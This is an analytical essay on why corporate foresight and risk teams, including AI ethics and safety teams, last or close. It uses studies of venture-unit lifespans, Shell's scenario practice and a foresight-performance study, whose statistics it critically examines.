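# Why internal foresight and risk teams survive or collapse inside commercial technology firms

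## What do internal foresight and risk teams do, and what counts as survival?

Corporate foresight is the practice of detecting change outside a firm early, interpreting it and acting on it. *Corporate foresight*, a review of 73 empirical articles by Marinković, Al-Tabbaa and colleagues (2022), traces the practice to the 1950s, when Gaston Berger in France and the RAND Corporation in the United States started separate schools of thinking about the future. Until the early 1990s, practitioners mostly used quantitative methods to predict developments. Companies now use a wider range of tools, and much of the work is preparing for several possible futures.

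A foresight team's main job is to study possible futures for the firm. A risk team's main job is to find and assess harms that the firm may suffer or cause. Risk teams at banks look for financial losses. In technology firms, the term "risk team" also covers AI ethics and AI safety staff, including those at AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind).

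Internal foresight and risk teams tell managers things that may lead to expense or delay, and they depend on those same managers for their budgets. Some teams last for decades, while others disappear within a year or two.

### What the teams produce

Foresight teams spend much of their time scanning. For *Corporate Foresight* (2011), Rohrbeck and Gemünden interviewed 107 people at 19 multinationals, nearly all European. Thirteen of the companies ran a continuous technology scan, typically tracking 200 to 400 technologies. The scan produces a list with estimates of when each technology will mature and when the firm could put it into a product. Deutsche Telekom's scouts instead watch competitors and start-ups. They publish a "radar", a chart that places each rival concept by business field and expected launch date, with a one-page description of each.

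Scenarios, which are detailed accounts of ways the future could go, take longer. Planners use them to test plans rather than to predict. Deutsche Bank Research wrote several covering the German economy's next 15 years. In the one its staff thought most probable, networks of firms created 15% of all value, up from 3% when the scenarios were written. The company set a goal of joining more such networks.

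Some foresight staff also argue with their colleagues. One company in the study employed six people full time to attend project presentations and milestone meetings and confront research teams with what they had seen elsewhere. Rohrbeck and Gemünden call this the opponent role. It accounts for only 51 of the 531 interview quotations they sorted by type of impact. The rest concern finding new product ideas or steering the firm towards new fields. This is a crude measure, but it suggests that colleagues mostly know a foresight team as a source of opportunities, which ought to make it more welcome than a risk team.

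Risk teams ordinarily produce assessments and reviews. In a bank, risk officers model possible losses, keep up with regulators, examine planned acquisitions and challenge the assumptions in business plans. In technology firms, responsible AI staff test whether a model treats some groups worse than others, try to make its outputs explicable, and document how it was built and where it failed. These AI tasks appear most often in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies. Such work used to depend on individual enthusiasts, but since 2023 researchers have found more dedicated jobs and more settled procedures.

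Risk teams come up against commercial deadlines when they review products for launch. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former AI ethics workers at technology companies. A few described a formal process in which the product team completes an impact assessment at the start, and a committee must approve the product if the answers point to a "sensitive use". Most had no such process. Product teams often came to them after the model had been trained and close to the launch date, when little could still be changed.

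### Why a firm finds them hard to value

The costs of foresight come before its benefits, if there are any. Salaries are due every month, and a delayed launch lowers revenue in the same quarter. *The value of strategic foresight*, from the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, drew on interviews with 400 senior executives and noted that the issues foresight deals with may affect a firm only after the usual planning cycle of two to three years. By then it is hard to show what the team contributed. In *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) tested whether firms with mature foresight practices do better later. They list the obstacles to showing a benefit: rivals find ways to offset the advantage, the economy shifts, and new entrants change how the industry competes.

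A risk team's benefit is often a harm that never happens, so a year without incidents looks the same whether the team prevented a disaster or none was coming. Repenning and Sterman (2001) describe this difficulty in the title of an article on process improvement, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*.

Managers can respond by asking for proof that the team may be unable to provide. Ali and colleagues interviewed a former intern at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down. He compared this to predicting the future, and saw no evidence that strong while he was there.

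Companies also delay responsible AI work. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that companies put it behind other AI development, and many describe pushback from leaders when it would cost money or hold up a launch. Delays can happen even when nobody objects to the work. One former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that nobody on the product teams opposed her suggestions, but that the answer might still be "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

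Kaplan and Mikes argue in *Risk Management—the Revealing Hand* that risk management, done well, adds value rather than holding the business back, because it lets a firm take on riskier projects than it otherwise could. That seems right in principle, and some ethics workers sell themselves this way, avoiding the word "ethics" and offering to help make a better product. But risk staff still have trouble getting credit, because when a risky project succeeds, the people who built it are the obvious ones to thank.

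### Decoupling and the four outcomes

A firm that cannot easily measure what a team achieves can keep the team and ignore it. This is an example of what organisation theorists call decoupling, a gap between a firm's stated policy and what it does, or between what it does and the result it says it wants. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) calls the first a gap between policy and practice and the second a gap between means and ends. A firm has the first if it promises a review before every launch and skips the reviews. It has the second if it holds every review and files the findings, but launches on the planned day regardless.

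Bromley and Powell argue that the gap between means and ends is now more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice, because outside pressure for accountability makes it harder to leave a policy wholly unimplemented. The gap between means and ends is also harder to see from outside, because the staff and their documents are real. It does not prove bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinationals through 359 interviews and found that when a firm's parts respond to outside pressure without central coordination, the gap between policy and practice may be deliberate or may emerge without anyone intending it.

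Whether a team still exists, whether its work continues and whether it influences decisions are therefore separate questions. A team has influence if it can change a decision, as shown by delayed launches, altered plans or reallocated money. These distinctions give four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Does a separate team exist? | Does the work go on? | Does it change decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
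| The team lasts with influence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The team lasts in name only | Yes | Often, as paperwork | Rarely or never |
| Absorption: the firm ends the team and gives its tasks and people to other teams | No | At least at first | Open |
| Closure: the firm ends the team and nobody takes over its tasks | No | No | No |

Absorption is hard to classify because an observer can infer very little from it about influence. The tasks may benefit from being closer to the engineers, or they may be neglected under managers with other priorities. A team that lasts in name only is also hard to classify, because it looks the same on an organisation chart as a team with influence and may even be growing.

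### How to observe influence

**Changed decisions** are the most direct evidence of a team's influence. When Volkswagen's sales were falling in the United States, it sent 23 managers to live and work around Los Angeles for 18 months. Rohrbeck and Gemünden report that the findings were the basis for introducing three new models there, and that a similar project in China led to four. But falling sales had already made the company willing to change, so the project may deserve only part of the credit. Managers can also cite a foresight study for something they had decided anyway. Influence can also be missed, because early advice shapes a plan before there is any decision on record to reverse. The number of reports written certainly does not count as evidence. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

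**Staff and budget.** Outsiders can sometimes count these, and a sharp cut is informative. A stable headcount is much less informative, because the product division may have tripled over the same period or the team may spend its days on forms. Deng and colleagues found practitioners worried that a lack of resources was reducing their own work to box-ticking.

Access to executives is usually judged by the reporting line, the chain of managers to whom a team answers. A risk team that answers to the head of product needs the goodwill of the person whose launch it may delay. Answering to the chief executive avoids that conflict, although chief executives have launch targets too. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes (2008) applied a broader test to chief risk officers at 15 large international banks in 2006 and 2007. She asked whether they worked to anticipate risks, had a formal process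 for vetting acquisitions, and were often involved in internal consulting and board-level decisions. The eight who stood out reported directly to the chief executive, had the ear of the board and its chairman, or both. One of them had played a central part in the bank's decision to enter the Chinese market.

Her ranking rests largely on what the officers reported, and officers can get a hearing without changing a decision. Organization charts also miss much of what gives risk managers influence. *How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015), a five-year study of two British banks, traced that influence to personal ties with decision makers and to the tools that risk managers built for them.

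**The power to delay a launch** is the formal power that matters most to a commercial firm, and few of the ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study seem to have had it. One former engineer told them that "No VP is willing to advocate for our team getting in the way" of a launch. Where the power exists on paper, it matters how often anyone has used it. A team that has never stopped a launch may be so respected that product managers fix problems in advance, or it may be too frightened to try. Only the history of particular launches can show which is true.

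**Freedom to publish** is the measure outsiders can see most easily, and a new restriction on what a team may release can be an early sign of trouble. But it is a weak measure of influence inside the firm. Critics who speak of "ethics washing" suspect that technology companies publish fairness toolkits and hold webinars while leaving their own products unexamined. And a team that advises on secret products may have a lot of influence without publishing anything.

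### A worked example

Suppose a technology firm has a ten-person risk team that reviews every new product and has the authority to delay a launch. The firm then dissolves the team. Eight members move to product groups and keep the same tasks, two resign, and nobody has the authority to delay a launch anymore.

*Existence* is simple: the team is gone.

*Work* scores about eight out of ten by headcount, but that figure could be misleading. If the two people who resigned were the ones who compared findings across products, nobody now does that, and the remaining eight each look at only one product.

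*Influence* has fallen at launch, because the reviewers have lost the formal power that matters most there. Each now also answers to someone with a product to ship. However, the eight may join projects earlier than before, and Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that their suggestions shaped a product when they were involved early. An observer would have to compare launches before and after the change to tell whether influence has been lost. If the old team held back four products a year and the dispersed staff now get four redesigned at an early stage, influence has changed its form, but it has gone if they get none redesigned.

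The outcome is therefore absorption. Most of the work continues, but the team's influence is presumed lost unless the record of later products shows otherwise. A newspaper could truthfully report that the firm had scrapped its risk team, and a spokesperson could truthfully reply that 80% of the team were still doing the same work, but readers would not learn from either whether those staff could still delay a product.

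Another danger of spreading the work around is that everyone assumes someone else has done it. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), an interview study of product managers, found this assumption mostly at larger and more specialised organisations. "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one manager said.

### Two biases in the evidence

Anyone who collects cases from the press will overestimate how often foresight and risk teams close, because closures are more newsworthy than survival. OpenAI's reorganisations of its safety teams drew wide coverage, while a team that did its job for another year at an industrial firm was not news. Academic case studies can lead to the opposite error. All 19 companies in Rohrbeck and Gemünden's study had foresight staff or managers to interview, so firms that had already closed such teams for good were unlikely to be included.

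The other bias comes from who talks. Former staff may have left after losing an argument, and their accounts of the team are partly about themselves. Company spokespeople have an interest in presenting continuity. People still inside often cannot speak. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 professionals to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

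Staff who stay also have an interest in how their work is judged. Rohrbeck and Gemünden worried that foresight workers would overstate their own impact, so they included 42 interviews with managers who used the results. However, 19 of those interviews were at Deutsche Telekom. At Volkswagen, the source of their most striking examples of changed decisions, only one of the nine interviewees used the results.

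Users can be just as unreliable in the other direction, because they may not know the team exists. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The most useful testimony tends to come from people speaking against their own interest, such as a former employee who credits the firm with delaying a product, or an executive who admits that the reviewers can no longer stop a product.

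## How long do such teams last, and how did Shell's last so long?

No study seems to have followed a set of foresight teams from founding to closure. Rohrbeck and Kum returned to the same firms after several years to study their performance, not whether the foresight staff were still there. Rohrbeck's earlier book, *Corporate Foresight*, compares how companies practise foresight but not how long their teams last.

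The closest comparison with usable numbers is to corporate venture units, small groups inside large companies that find and fund new businesses. When these units buy stakes in outside start-ups, this is usually called corporate venture capital. Like a foresight team, a venture unit looks outside the firm, costs money now and produces results late, if at all. Many firms start one partly to get a "window" on new technologies, which is close to what a scanning team provides.

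Venture units are an imperfect comparison for foresight teams. A venture unit needs an investment fund as well as salaries, so closing it saves more money. It also makes deals that outsiders can count. Foresight teams might last longer because they cost less, or they might close sooner because nobody outside the company would notice.

### How long venture units last

Song Ma's *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* (2020) has the largest sample and traces venture units at American public companies. For *Ambidexterity and Survival in Corporate Venture Units* (2014), Hill and Birkinshaw surveyed the heads of units in 2001 and checked two years later which units were still investing. Gaba and Dokko's *Learning to let go* (2016) follows units at American information technology firms. For *Rise & Fall of Corporate Entrepreneurship* (2025), Lang, Ortt and colleagues asked people at three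 German companies why their units had closed.

| Study | Units | Followed until | Closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma | 381, founded 1980–2006 | March 2015 | 329; median life four years, mean about six |
| Hill and Birkinshaw | 95, active in 2001 | December 2003 | 22 (23%) |
| Gaba and Dokko | 70, in the years 1992–2008 | 2008 | 19 (27%) |
| Lang and colleagues | 3, chosen because they had closed | Closure | All 3, after about two, four and two years |

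The percentages in the two middle rows are less severe than Ma's, but both samples over-represent units that last. Hill and Birkinshaw started with 447 listed units and found that 120 were already inactive when they tried to contact them. The 95 that replied had therefore survived at least until the survey. Gaba and Dokko counted only units with dedicated staff, and generally treated a unit as abandoned only after four years without a new investment.

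Other published averages are much shorter. Hill and Birkinshaw cite an average of 2.2 years for the wave of units that ended with the dot-com crash. Gaba's INSEAD Knowledge article *Why Do So Many Corporate VCs Die Young?* gives a historical American average of one year. An average calculated soon after a boom will understate how long units last if it covers only those that have closed, because it leaves out the durable ones that are still running.

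Ma's four-year median has a milder form of this problem, since it leaves out 52 units that were still investing. All of them had started by 2006, so each was at least eight years old at the cut-off. Of the full 381 units, 40% had closed by the end of their third year, 45% by the end of the fourth and 51% by the end of the fifth, so five years is a fairer median.

Hill and Birkinshaw count a unit as surviving only if it is still investing inside its original parent company, so a unit can fail this test even if its work continues. When Nokia reduced its holding in Nokia Venture Partners to a minority stake in 2005, the unit became an independent fund called BlueRun Ventures, and its people carried on investing. Foresight work can likewise continue after a firm absorbs the team that did it.

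A unit can also exist for years without making new investments. Ma counted the years in which each unit made none. Among units that lasted ten years or more, the median was six such years. Units that lasted exactly eight years typically had one four-year pause in the middle. Many of the long-lived units were thus dormant for half their lives, which checking only whether they existed would not reveal.

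### The arithmetic of a fifty-year team

If the same share of surviving units closes every year, and half have closed after *m* years, then the share still open after *t* years is 0.5^(*t*/*m*) and the share that closes each year is 1 − 0.5^(1/*m*). The table gives these shares for Ma's published median and for the corrected one.

| Median life | Share closing each year | Still open at 10 years | Still open at 50 years | Still open at 60 years |
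|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 16% | 18% | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 5 years | 13% | 25% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,100 |

Shell's scenario practice is about 60 years old, so it belongs in the last column. One extra year in the median makes a team eight times as likely to survive that long, which is a good reason not to rely on either figure. With a five-year median, about one team in 4,000 would last 60 years by luck alone, so Shell's record could need no special explanation.

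The closure rate probably isn't constant, however. Among the units in Ma's sample that had closed, about 18% a year closed in the first three years and about 11% a year in the next six. Including the 52 active units lowers these rates to roughly 15% and 8%, but the rate still falls after the first three years. More units also reached ten years than the formula predicts, up to 37% of the full sample rather than 25%.

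The closure rate could fall with age for two reasons. Units may become safer as they make friends and managers get used to them. Or some may be fragile from the start and close early, leaving the sturdier ones. In the second case, age itself hasn't helped the survivors, which matters to anyone hoping to learn from them.

In an invented example, 50 of 100 new units are fragile, with a 30% chance of closing each year, and 50 are sturdy, with a 3% chance. These chances stay the same as the units age. After three years 63 units are left and after ten years 38, close to the 60% and at most 37% in Ma's sample. After fifty years 11 are still open, or about one in nine rather than one in a thousand.

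Ma's data are not enough to tell which of these pictures is right, because no unit in the sample was more than 35 years old. The odds of a unit reaching fifty depend almost entirely on how many sturdy units there are, and the median is a poor guide to that number.

Closures also cluster in time, so a constant yearly rate doesn't describe them well. Corporate venture investment fell by 81% in the first quarter of 2001, according to Gaba and Dokko. Diageo, Marks & Spencer and Ericsson were among the companies that closed their venture units after the boom, according to *The Future of Corporate Venturing* in MIT Sloan Management Review. A unit's chances of survival depended a good deal on whether it was founded in 1992 or 1999.

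### Why firms close venture units

Ma's evidence is mostly against the obvious explanation that venture units close because they fail. Ma considered three possible purposes for the units and worked out what each would imply about when they close. If the units were perks for managers, they should last a long time and close when the chief executive changes. If companies wanted financial returns, the units should also last, since the parent's knowledge of its industry stays useful. If companies wanted to learn from start-ups while their own research was weak, the units should close once that research recovered.

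The evidence best supported the last prediction. Companies tended to start units after their own patenting had declined and to close them after it had picked up. A company whose yearly patent applications had grown about 2.7-fold since the unit began was about 43% more likely to close it in a given year than one whose patenting had not changed. Changes of chief executive had no detectable effect. Short-lived units did not pick worse start-ups, since 57% of investments with a known outcome succeeded both for units that closed within three years and for those that lasted ten or more.

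A company that hires a foresight team because its leaders feel lost may stop funding the team once they feel more confident, even if the team helped and nobody thinks it did badly.

Gaba and Bhattacharya (2012), in *Aspirations, innovation, and corporate venture capital*, found a somewhat different pattern among information technology firms from 1992 to 2003. A company was least likely to end its unit when its innovation was closest to the level it aspired to by comparison with its peers. Both results suggest that a company that recovers and pulls well ahead of its rivals no longer seems to need the unit. If it only draws level with them, Ma's result suggests that the unit is in danger, while Gaba and Bhattacharya's suggests that it is fairly safe. The samples cover different industries and years, so both could be right.

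People who run or advise venture units tend to blame new chief executives when units close. *Steer Clear of Corporate Venture Capital Pitfalls* warns that units often do not survive the first change in company leadership. One of the German cases fits this pattern. A car-industry company with about 100,000 employees opened a unit in 2016 to develop new digital business models. A new chief executive then refocused the company on its core business and judged projects by cash flow. The unit would have needed different staff and its third major redesign in four years to fit the new strategy. The company sold it in 2020.

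Timing partly reconciles this with Ma's null result. Hill and Birkinshaw put the average tenure of a large company's chief executive at six years, and half of all venture units close within five. Many units will therefore close before their first change of chief executive. Some new chief executives also start or protect units, which in a large sample would offset the closures that other new chief executives cause.

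Impatience probably does more widespread damage. Hill and Birkinshaw point out that venture funds usually need seven or eight years before they can show a return. Companies change strategy more often than that, so executives tend to decide a unit's fate before anyone can know whether it has worked. The problem is worse for a foresight team that looks fifteen or thirty years ahead.

Lang and colleagues list nine reasons for closure, seven from theory and two from their cases. They separate closures with causes outside the unit, such as a recession or a new strategy, from those caused by dissatisfaction with it. The clearest example of an outside cause is the venture capital unit of a car-industry company with about 150,000 employees. The unit began work in 2022, invested in two start-ups and three funds, and met its targets. The company closed it anyway in 2024, because the industry's outlook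 had worsened and management wanted technologies that would earn money within a reasonable time.

Dissatisfaction is harder to define, because a company can be disappointed without having said what it wanted. An adhesives manufacturer with about 1,000 employees gave a five-person unit a budget and a loose instruction to explore digital business models. The unit set its own goals and kept them "under the radar" to work more freely. Its members thought they had years to build one promising idea, while management thought of them as a think tank and expected a prototype every two weeks. The unit lasted from 2017 to 2019. Lang and colleagues call this perceived failure, as distinct from missing an agreed target. They found that where goals were vague, management's subjective judgement of the unit was always negative.

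That last observation calls for caution because all three units had closed and the interviewees had all worked in them. The interviews therefore leave out the reasons of the executives who made the decisions, and vague goals may be just as common in units that survive. Still, foresight teams have especially vague goals by nature, and having no targets protects a team only while somebody senior is satisfied with it.

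### What helps a unit last

Hill and Birkinshaw tested whether relationships keep a unit open by asking unit heads how often their staff talked with senior executives, the company's other business units and outside venture capitalists. Units with more contact of all three kinds were more likely to both build new abilities for the parent company and make better use of those it already had. Units that did both were in turn more likely to be open at the end of 2003.

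In *Strategy-organization configurations in corporate venture units* (2008), the same researchers had argued that units that exploit a company's existing strengths would survive longer. In their later study, exploitation alone had no significant effect on survival, and exploration alone had only a marginal one. A unit gives its parent little that is new if it stays too close, but if it strays too far, few colleagues would object to losing it.

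The sample includes only 22 closures, which is small for such a complex model. The model links relationships to survival through this double role, and the last link fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Causation may also be reversed, since executives make time for units they already intend to keep. But the researchers measured contact two years before they checked which units had survived, so hindsight cannot have influenced the answers.

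Gaba and Dokko found that units staffed largely by people from elsewhere in the company were more likely to close. They had expected the opposite, because such people know the company's strategy and have friends in other departments. Units with at least one former venture capitalist were less likely to close, as were units that had made many investments. Gaba's explanation is that insiders watch the company's competitors and, when those competitors close their units, take it as a sign to close their own. People with long experience are more willing to trust what they have seen for themselves.

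These two studies are more compatible than they first appear. Contacts inside the company help a team, but it also needs a skill that the rest of the company lacks, because a team with only contacts is easy to imitate and give up.

### How Shell's scenario team began

In 1965 Royal Dutch Shell introduced a computer-driven system called the Unified Planning Machinery. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) describes it as an attempt to bring more discipline to cash-flow planning. The system set out plans for the whole chain of the business, from extracting oil to loading tankers and beyond. Such a system depends on its forecasts, so if the price or supply of oil changes abruptly, the plans are wrong at every stage.

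Shell's scenario work began in 1967, when Jimmy Davidson and Ted Newland, with help from Henk Alkema and the French planner Pierre Wack, started long-term studies of alternative futures. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* describes how they drew on the Hudson Institute, which the former RAND analyst Herman Kahn had founded in 1961. The studies looked ahead to the year 2000 and covered raw materials, international politics and cultural values. One purpose was to test whether growth could continue indefinitely. Shell's planners thus learned from people who already knew the method. The venture units Gaba and Dokko studied tended to last longer when they had this kind of outside expertise.

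The team also had the attention of Shell's senior leadership. In *Scenarios over 50 years* (2022), the economist Michael Jefferson recalls that, before he worked at Shell, he first came across alternative scenarios through Sir David Barran. Barran chaired Shell Transport and Trading, one of the group's two parent companies, from 1967 to 1972.

Wack led the scenario team from 1971 to 1981, according to *Scenario Team Leaders*. The team sat in Group Planning, the central planning department in London, where it could speak to the group's managing directors. By 1973 it had shown Shell's management early scenarios of a world oil crisis. The Yom Kippur War broke out that October, and Arab producers responded to Western support for Israel with an oil embargo. Fuel shortages, a recession and a stock market crash followed.

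Shell (2013) wrote in a booklet marking 40 years of its scenarios that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". The scenarios also included choices Shell could make to limit the harm.

The embargo came at a lucky time for the team as well as for the company. The team's work was about six years old by then, and more than half of Ma's venture units had closed by that age. If oil had stayed cheap until 1985, the planners would have had to defend nearly two decades of scenarios about a crisis that had not come. Instead, they had a famous early success that every later planner at Shell could point to.

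### Why it lasted

Wack retired in 1982, and the practice continued under others. His departure was a more telling test than the 1973 oil crisis, because a team built around one gifted person often ends when that person leaves. Shell kept producing scenarios through the oil price collapses of 1986 and 1998, when it could easily have stopped to save money. In 2008 it published two scenarios for world energy up to 2050, and in 2025 it was still publishing new ones. Kupers and Wilkinson write in *The Essence of Scenarios* that the practice has survived for almost half a century. "Practice" is the right word because the staff and methods have changed many times.

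Several explanations are plausible, and the evidence does not allow a firm ranking.

André Bénard, a former group managing director, said that scenarios were better at making people think about the future than the forecasting techniques Shell had used before. According to Saïd Business School's *Pierre Wack Memorial Library*, Wack wanted not only to inform managers but to change how they pictured the world, so that they would notice different things and draw different conclusions. Executives who come to rely on conversations about scenarios will probably defend the people who provide them. These conversations also resemble the regular contact with senior people that helped the venture units Hill and Birkinshaw studied.

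Long-range planning suits the oil business because a field or a refinery may operate for decades. A planner who looks fifteen to thirty years ahead is discussing assets that the company is paying for today. In a firm that replaces its products every year, the same planner would be discussing products nobody has thought of yet. Shell's long-lived assets could account for much of its record, and a software company cannot copy that advantage.

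*Ghost in a Shell*, a historical article on Shell's scenarios, proposes that the company also used them to answer two sets of outside critics. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, and the Club of Rome, which warned about limits to economic growth, both treated oil as a limited resource. Shell's scenarios depicted a future oil market full of innovation and sustainable solutions. If this reading is right, the team had a second source of support, because a company can keep planners who change few investments if they help it argue with governments and the public.

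That would both help and hurt the team's influence. Planners whose work the company publishes have an incentive to avoid futures that embarrass it, but the futures most worth warning managers about are often embarrassing. The article does not show that this happened at Shell.

Much of the favourable evidence comes from people connected to Shell. Wilkinson spent nearly a decade on the scenario team, and Kupers was a senior executive at the company. For their book, they interviewed almost every living veteran of the operation, along with top executives. These interviews are an excellent guide to how the team worked but weaker evidence of why it lasted, because there is no matching set from oil companies that tried scenarios and gave them up. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether the habits of Shell's planners helped the team survive, since planners at those other companies may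 have had the same habits.

### Daimler and Siemens

Daimler also kept a team for decades. It set up its Society and Technology Research Group in Berlin in 1979, and the group was still at work in 2015. If units closed at a constant rate and had a median life of five years, only about one in 150 would last that long. Like Shell, Daimler makes expensive decisions that take years to play out, because a new car takes a long time to develop and then stays on sale for most of a decade.

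Some of these efforts have no clear lifespan. Siemens, for example, built foresight into innovation management, from generating ideas to choosing among them, and much depended on how motivated the participating employees were and whether the rest of the company accepted the process. Such an arrangement can outlast any particular team, but it can also fade without anyone announcing its end, as people stop attending the workshops or using the results.

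Three famous companies cannot show that foresight teams usually last longer than venture units, because a team that closes early rarely gets a history.

### Did a long life bring influence?

Shell claims that its managers were mentally prepared for the 1973 oil crisis. That would have been useful, since a rival might lose months to disbelief, but a state of mind is difficult to check forty years later. Better evidence would be a refinery that Shell cancelled or a contract that it rewrote before October 1973 because of the scenarios, while comparable companies carried on as before. Shell's later performance would not settle the question either, since the embargo affected each oil company differently.

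Jefferson, who knew the work closely, thinks that considering a wide range of possible futures should be very valuable to companies and society, but he calls the record of how people have used past scenarios "mixed". They heeded the signals in some cases and have not "yet" done so in others. A team can be right about the future and well known internally, and still fail to persuade the company to follow its advice.

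Businesses and governments around the world adopted Shell's scenario method, and strategy+business ranks it among the few management innovations that came out of a working company. This fame probably protected the team, because closing a celebrated department is awkward, but it is weak evidence of how often Shell's own managers changed a plan because of the scenarios.

The venture units give some reason to doubt that longer-lived units have more influence. Ma found that after a parent company invested in a start-up, it became more likely to cite that start-up's patents in its own, which suggests that its engineers were using what the unit had found. This held even for start-ups that later failed. Yet half of the closed units had shut within four years, often when the parent's own research was recovering. Some of them may have changed more at their parent companies in that time than a dormant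 unit did in twelve years.

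## Does foresight pay, and does the payoff protect the team?

A foresight team that could show it raised profits would have a strong case at budget time. The best-known attempt to show this is *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, in which Rohrbeck and Kum scored firms' foresight practices in 2008 and compared the scores with financial results from 2015. Its two often-quoted findings are that well-prepared firms were 33% more profitable than average and that their market value grew 200% faster.

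In autumn 2008 the researchers invited 467 European multinationals, each with annual revenue above €100 million, to fill in a questionnaire. 135 took part, but 52 gave incomplete or inconsistent data, which left 83, or 18% of the firms invited. The researchers later found profit figures for 70 of the 83. Only 42 of those 70 were publicly traded, so the results on market value cover about half of the 83.

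All the firms in the sample already practised foresight to some degree, so the study compares better practice with worse and cannot show what happens to a firm that practises no foresight.

### How the score works

Future preparedness measures how well a firm's foresight practices match what its environment requires. Rohrbeck and Kum compare foresight to quick reflexes, which help more in table tennis than in chess.

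The researchers call the level of a firm's practices its maturity and divide it into three parts. *Perceiving* means noticing change outside the firm. *Prospecting* means working out what the change implies, for example with scenarios. *Probing* means trying out a response, such as a prototype or a small new venture. One manager at each firm answered 35 questions about these practices on a five-point scale. A part is at level 1 if its average score is below 2, level 2 if it is from 2 to just under 3, level 3 if it is from 3 to just under 4, and level 4 if it is 4 or more. The firm's maturity is the lowest of its three levels, because the researchers assume that the weakest part limits the whole.

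The same manager answered ten questions about the firm's environment, four on its complexity, such as the number of competitors, and six on its volatility, such as how predictable technological change is. The firm's need for foresight is the higher of its complexity and volatility levels, since either could be reason enough to prepare.

| Maturity compared with need | Label |
|---|---|
| Equal | Vigilant |
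| Higher | Neurotic |
| One level lower | Vulnerable |
| Two or more levels lower | In danger |

Suppose a firm scores 4 for perceiving, 3 for prospecting and 2 for probing, and its environment scores 2 for complexity and 4 for volatility. The firm notices nearly everything but does too little about it, so its maturity is only 2. Its need is 4, which puts it "in danger". If the researchers had used averages, maturity and need would both be 3 and the firm would be "vigilant".

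A single answer can also change the label. If the firm's 12 answers on probing add up to 35, the average is 2.92 and the level is 2. One more point on one answer raises both the average and the level to 3, which improves the firm's label to "vulnerable".

A firm can be "vigilant" while doing little foresight, if it has level 1 practices in a level 1 environment.

In 2008, 62% of the firms needed foresight at level 3 or 4, but only 29% had practices at those levels. The researchers classed 36% as vigilant, 16% as neurotic and 48% as vulnerable or in danger. The scoring compared each firm's weakest practice with its strongest need, which makes shortfalls common and partly explains the 48%.

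Later surveys by Rohrbeck's group found even fewer prepared firms. *Making Organisations FIT to Drive Desirable Futures* (Rohrbeck and Ram, 2019) found three in four firms unprepared. In a talk, Rohrbeck (2024, *Institutionalizing Strategic Foresight*) presented preliminary results from 209 organisations, of which fewer than one in five were systematically prepared. The model behind those results had five levels rather than four and counted a firm's strategy as part of its need for foresight, so these figures don't show that firms have become worse at foresight. The three practices remain in use, and *Why strategic foresight ensures your organization is ready for the future* (Chehade and Rohrbeck, 2025) announced a self-assessment tool for companies and public bodies based on the same approach.

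### What the five tests found

For most of their tests, Rohrbeck and Kum compared each firm with its own industry. They called the most profitable fifth of an industry outperformers and the least profitable fifth underperformers.

| Test | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Later performance | Preparedness in 2008 with profitability in 2015 | Vigilant firms made up 63% of outperformers and 24% of underperformers |
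| Same-year performance | Preparedness in 2008 with profitability in 2008 | Outperformers were less well prepared than underperformers |
| Migration | Moves between performance groups over the period | Vigilant firms: 40% rose, 55% stayed, 5% fell. Other firms: 9% rose, 91% stayed or fell |
| Case histories | What 15 firms that fitted the prediction had done | Ten successful firms had several foresight practices; five unsuccessful ones had few or did not act on them |
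| Average payoff | Vigilant firms with the average for all firms | Profitability of 16% against 12%; growth in market value of 75% against 25% |

No neurotic or in-danger firm was an outperformer on profit in 2015. On market value, vigilant firms again made up a larger share of the outperformers than of the underperformers.

The two famous figures come from the average payoff. Profitability of 16% is four percentage points, or a third, higher than 12%. Growth of 75% is three times growth of 25%, or "200% more". The second figure sounds larger than it is. If two firms were each worth €100 million in 2008, the vigilant one would be worth €175 million in 2015, 40% more than the other's €125 million. Its value would have grown by about 8.3% a year, compared with about 3.2% for the other firm.

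Vulnerable firms, which had too little foresight, were 37% less profitable than vigilant ones, but their market value still grew by about 38%, more than the sample average. Neurotic firms, which had more foresight than they needed, had the worst growth, losing 6% of their value. The researchers suggest that such firms may lack persistence or fail to carry out new plans. A finance director could use the neurotic firms' result to argue that a foresight team is too big, but there were only about 13 such firms in 2008, and probably fewer with market data.

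Aarhus University, where Rohrbeck worked, publicised the results in a press release, *Corporate foresight improves company performance* (Schrøder, 2018). In it, Rohrbeck said that the results also applied to Danish companies of all sizes. The study does not support that claim. It left out smaller firms because they tend to practise foresight informally, in ways the questionnaire would have missed.

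### How strong the evidence is

Rohrbeck and Kum treated any difference above 15% as significant. Statisticians normally call a difference significant if chance would rarely produce one that large, and that depends on the number of firms. In a group of 16 firms, a difference of three firms is 19%, enough to pass the 15% threshold.

The main result might well pass a proper significance test. The researchers give percentages rather than counts, but the percentages would fit 10 vigilant firms among 16 outperformers and 4 among 17 underperformers. With those counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. That is just under the usual 5% threshold, but the real counts may differ.

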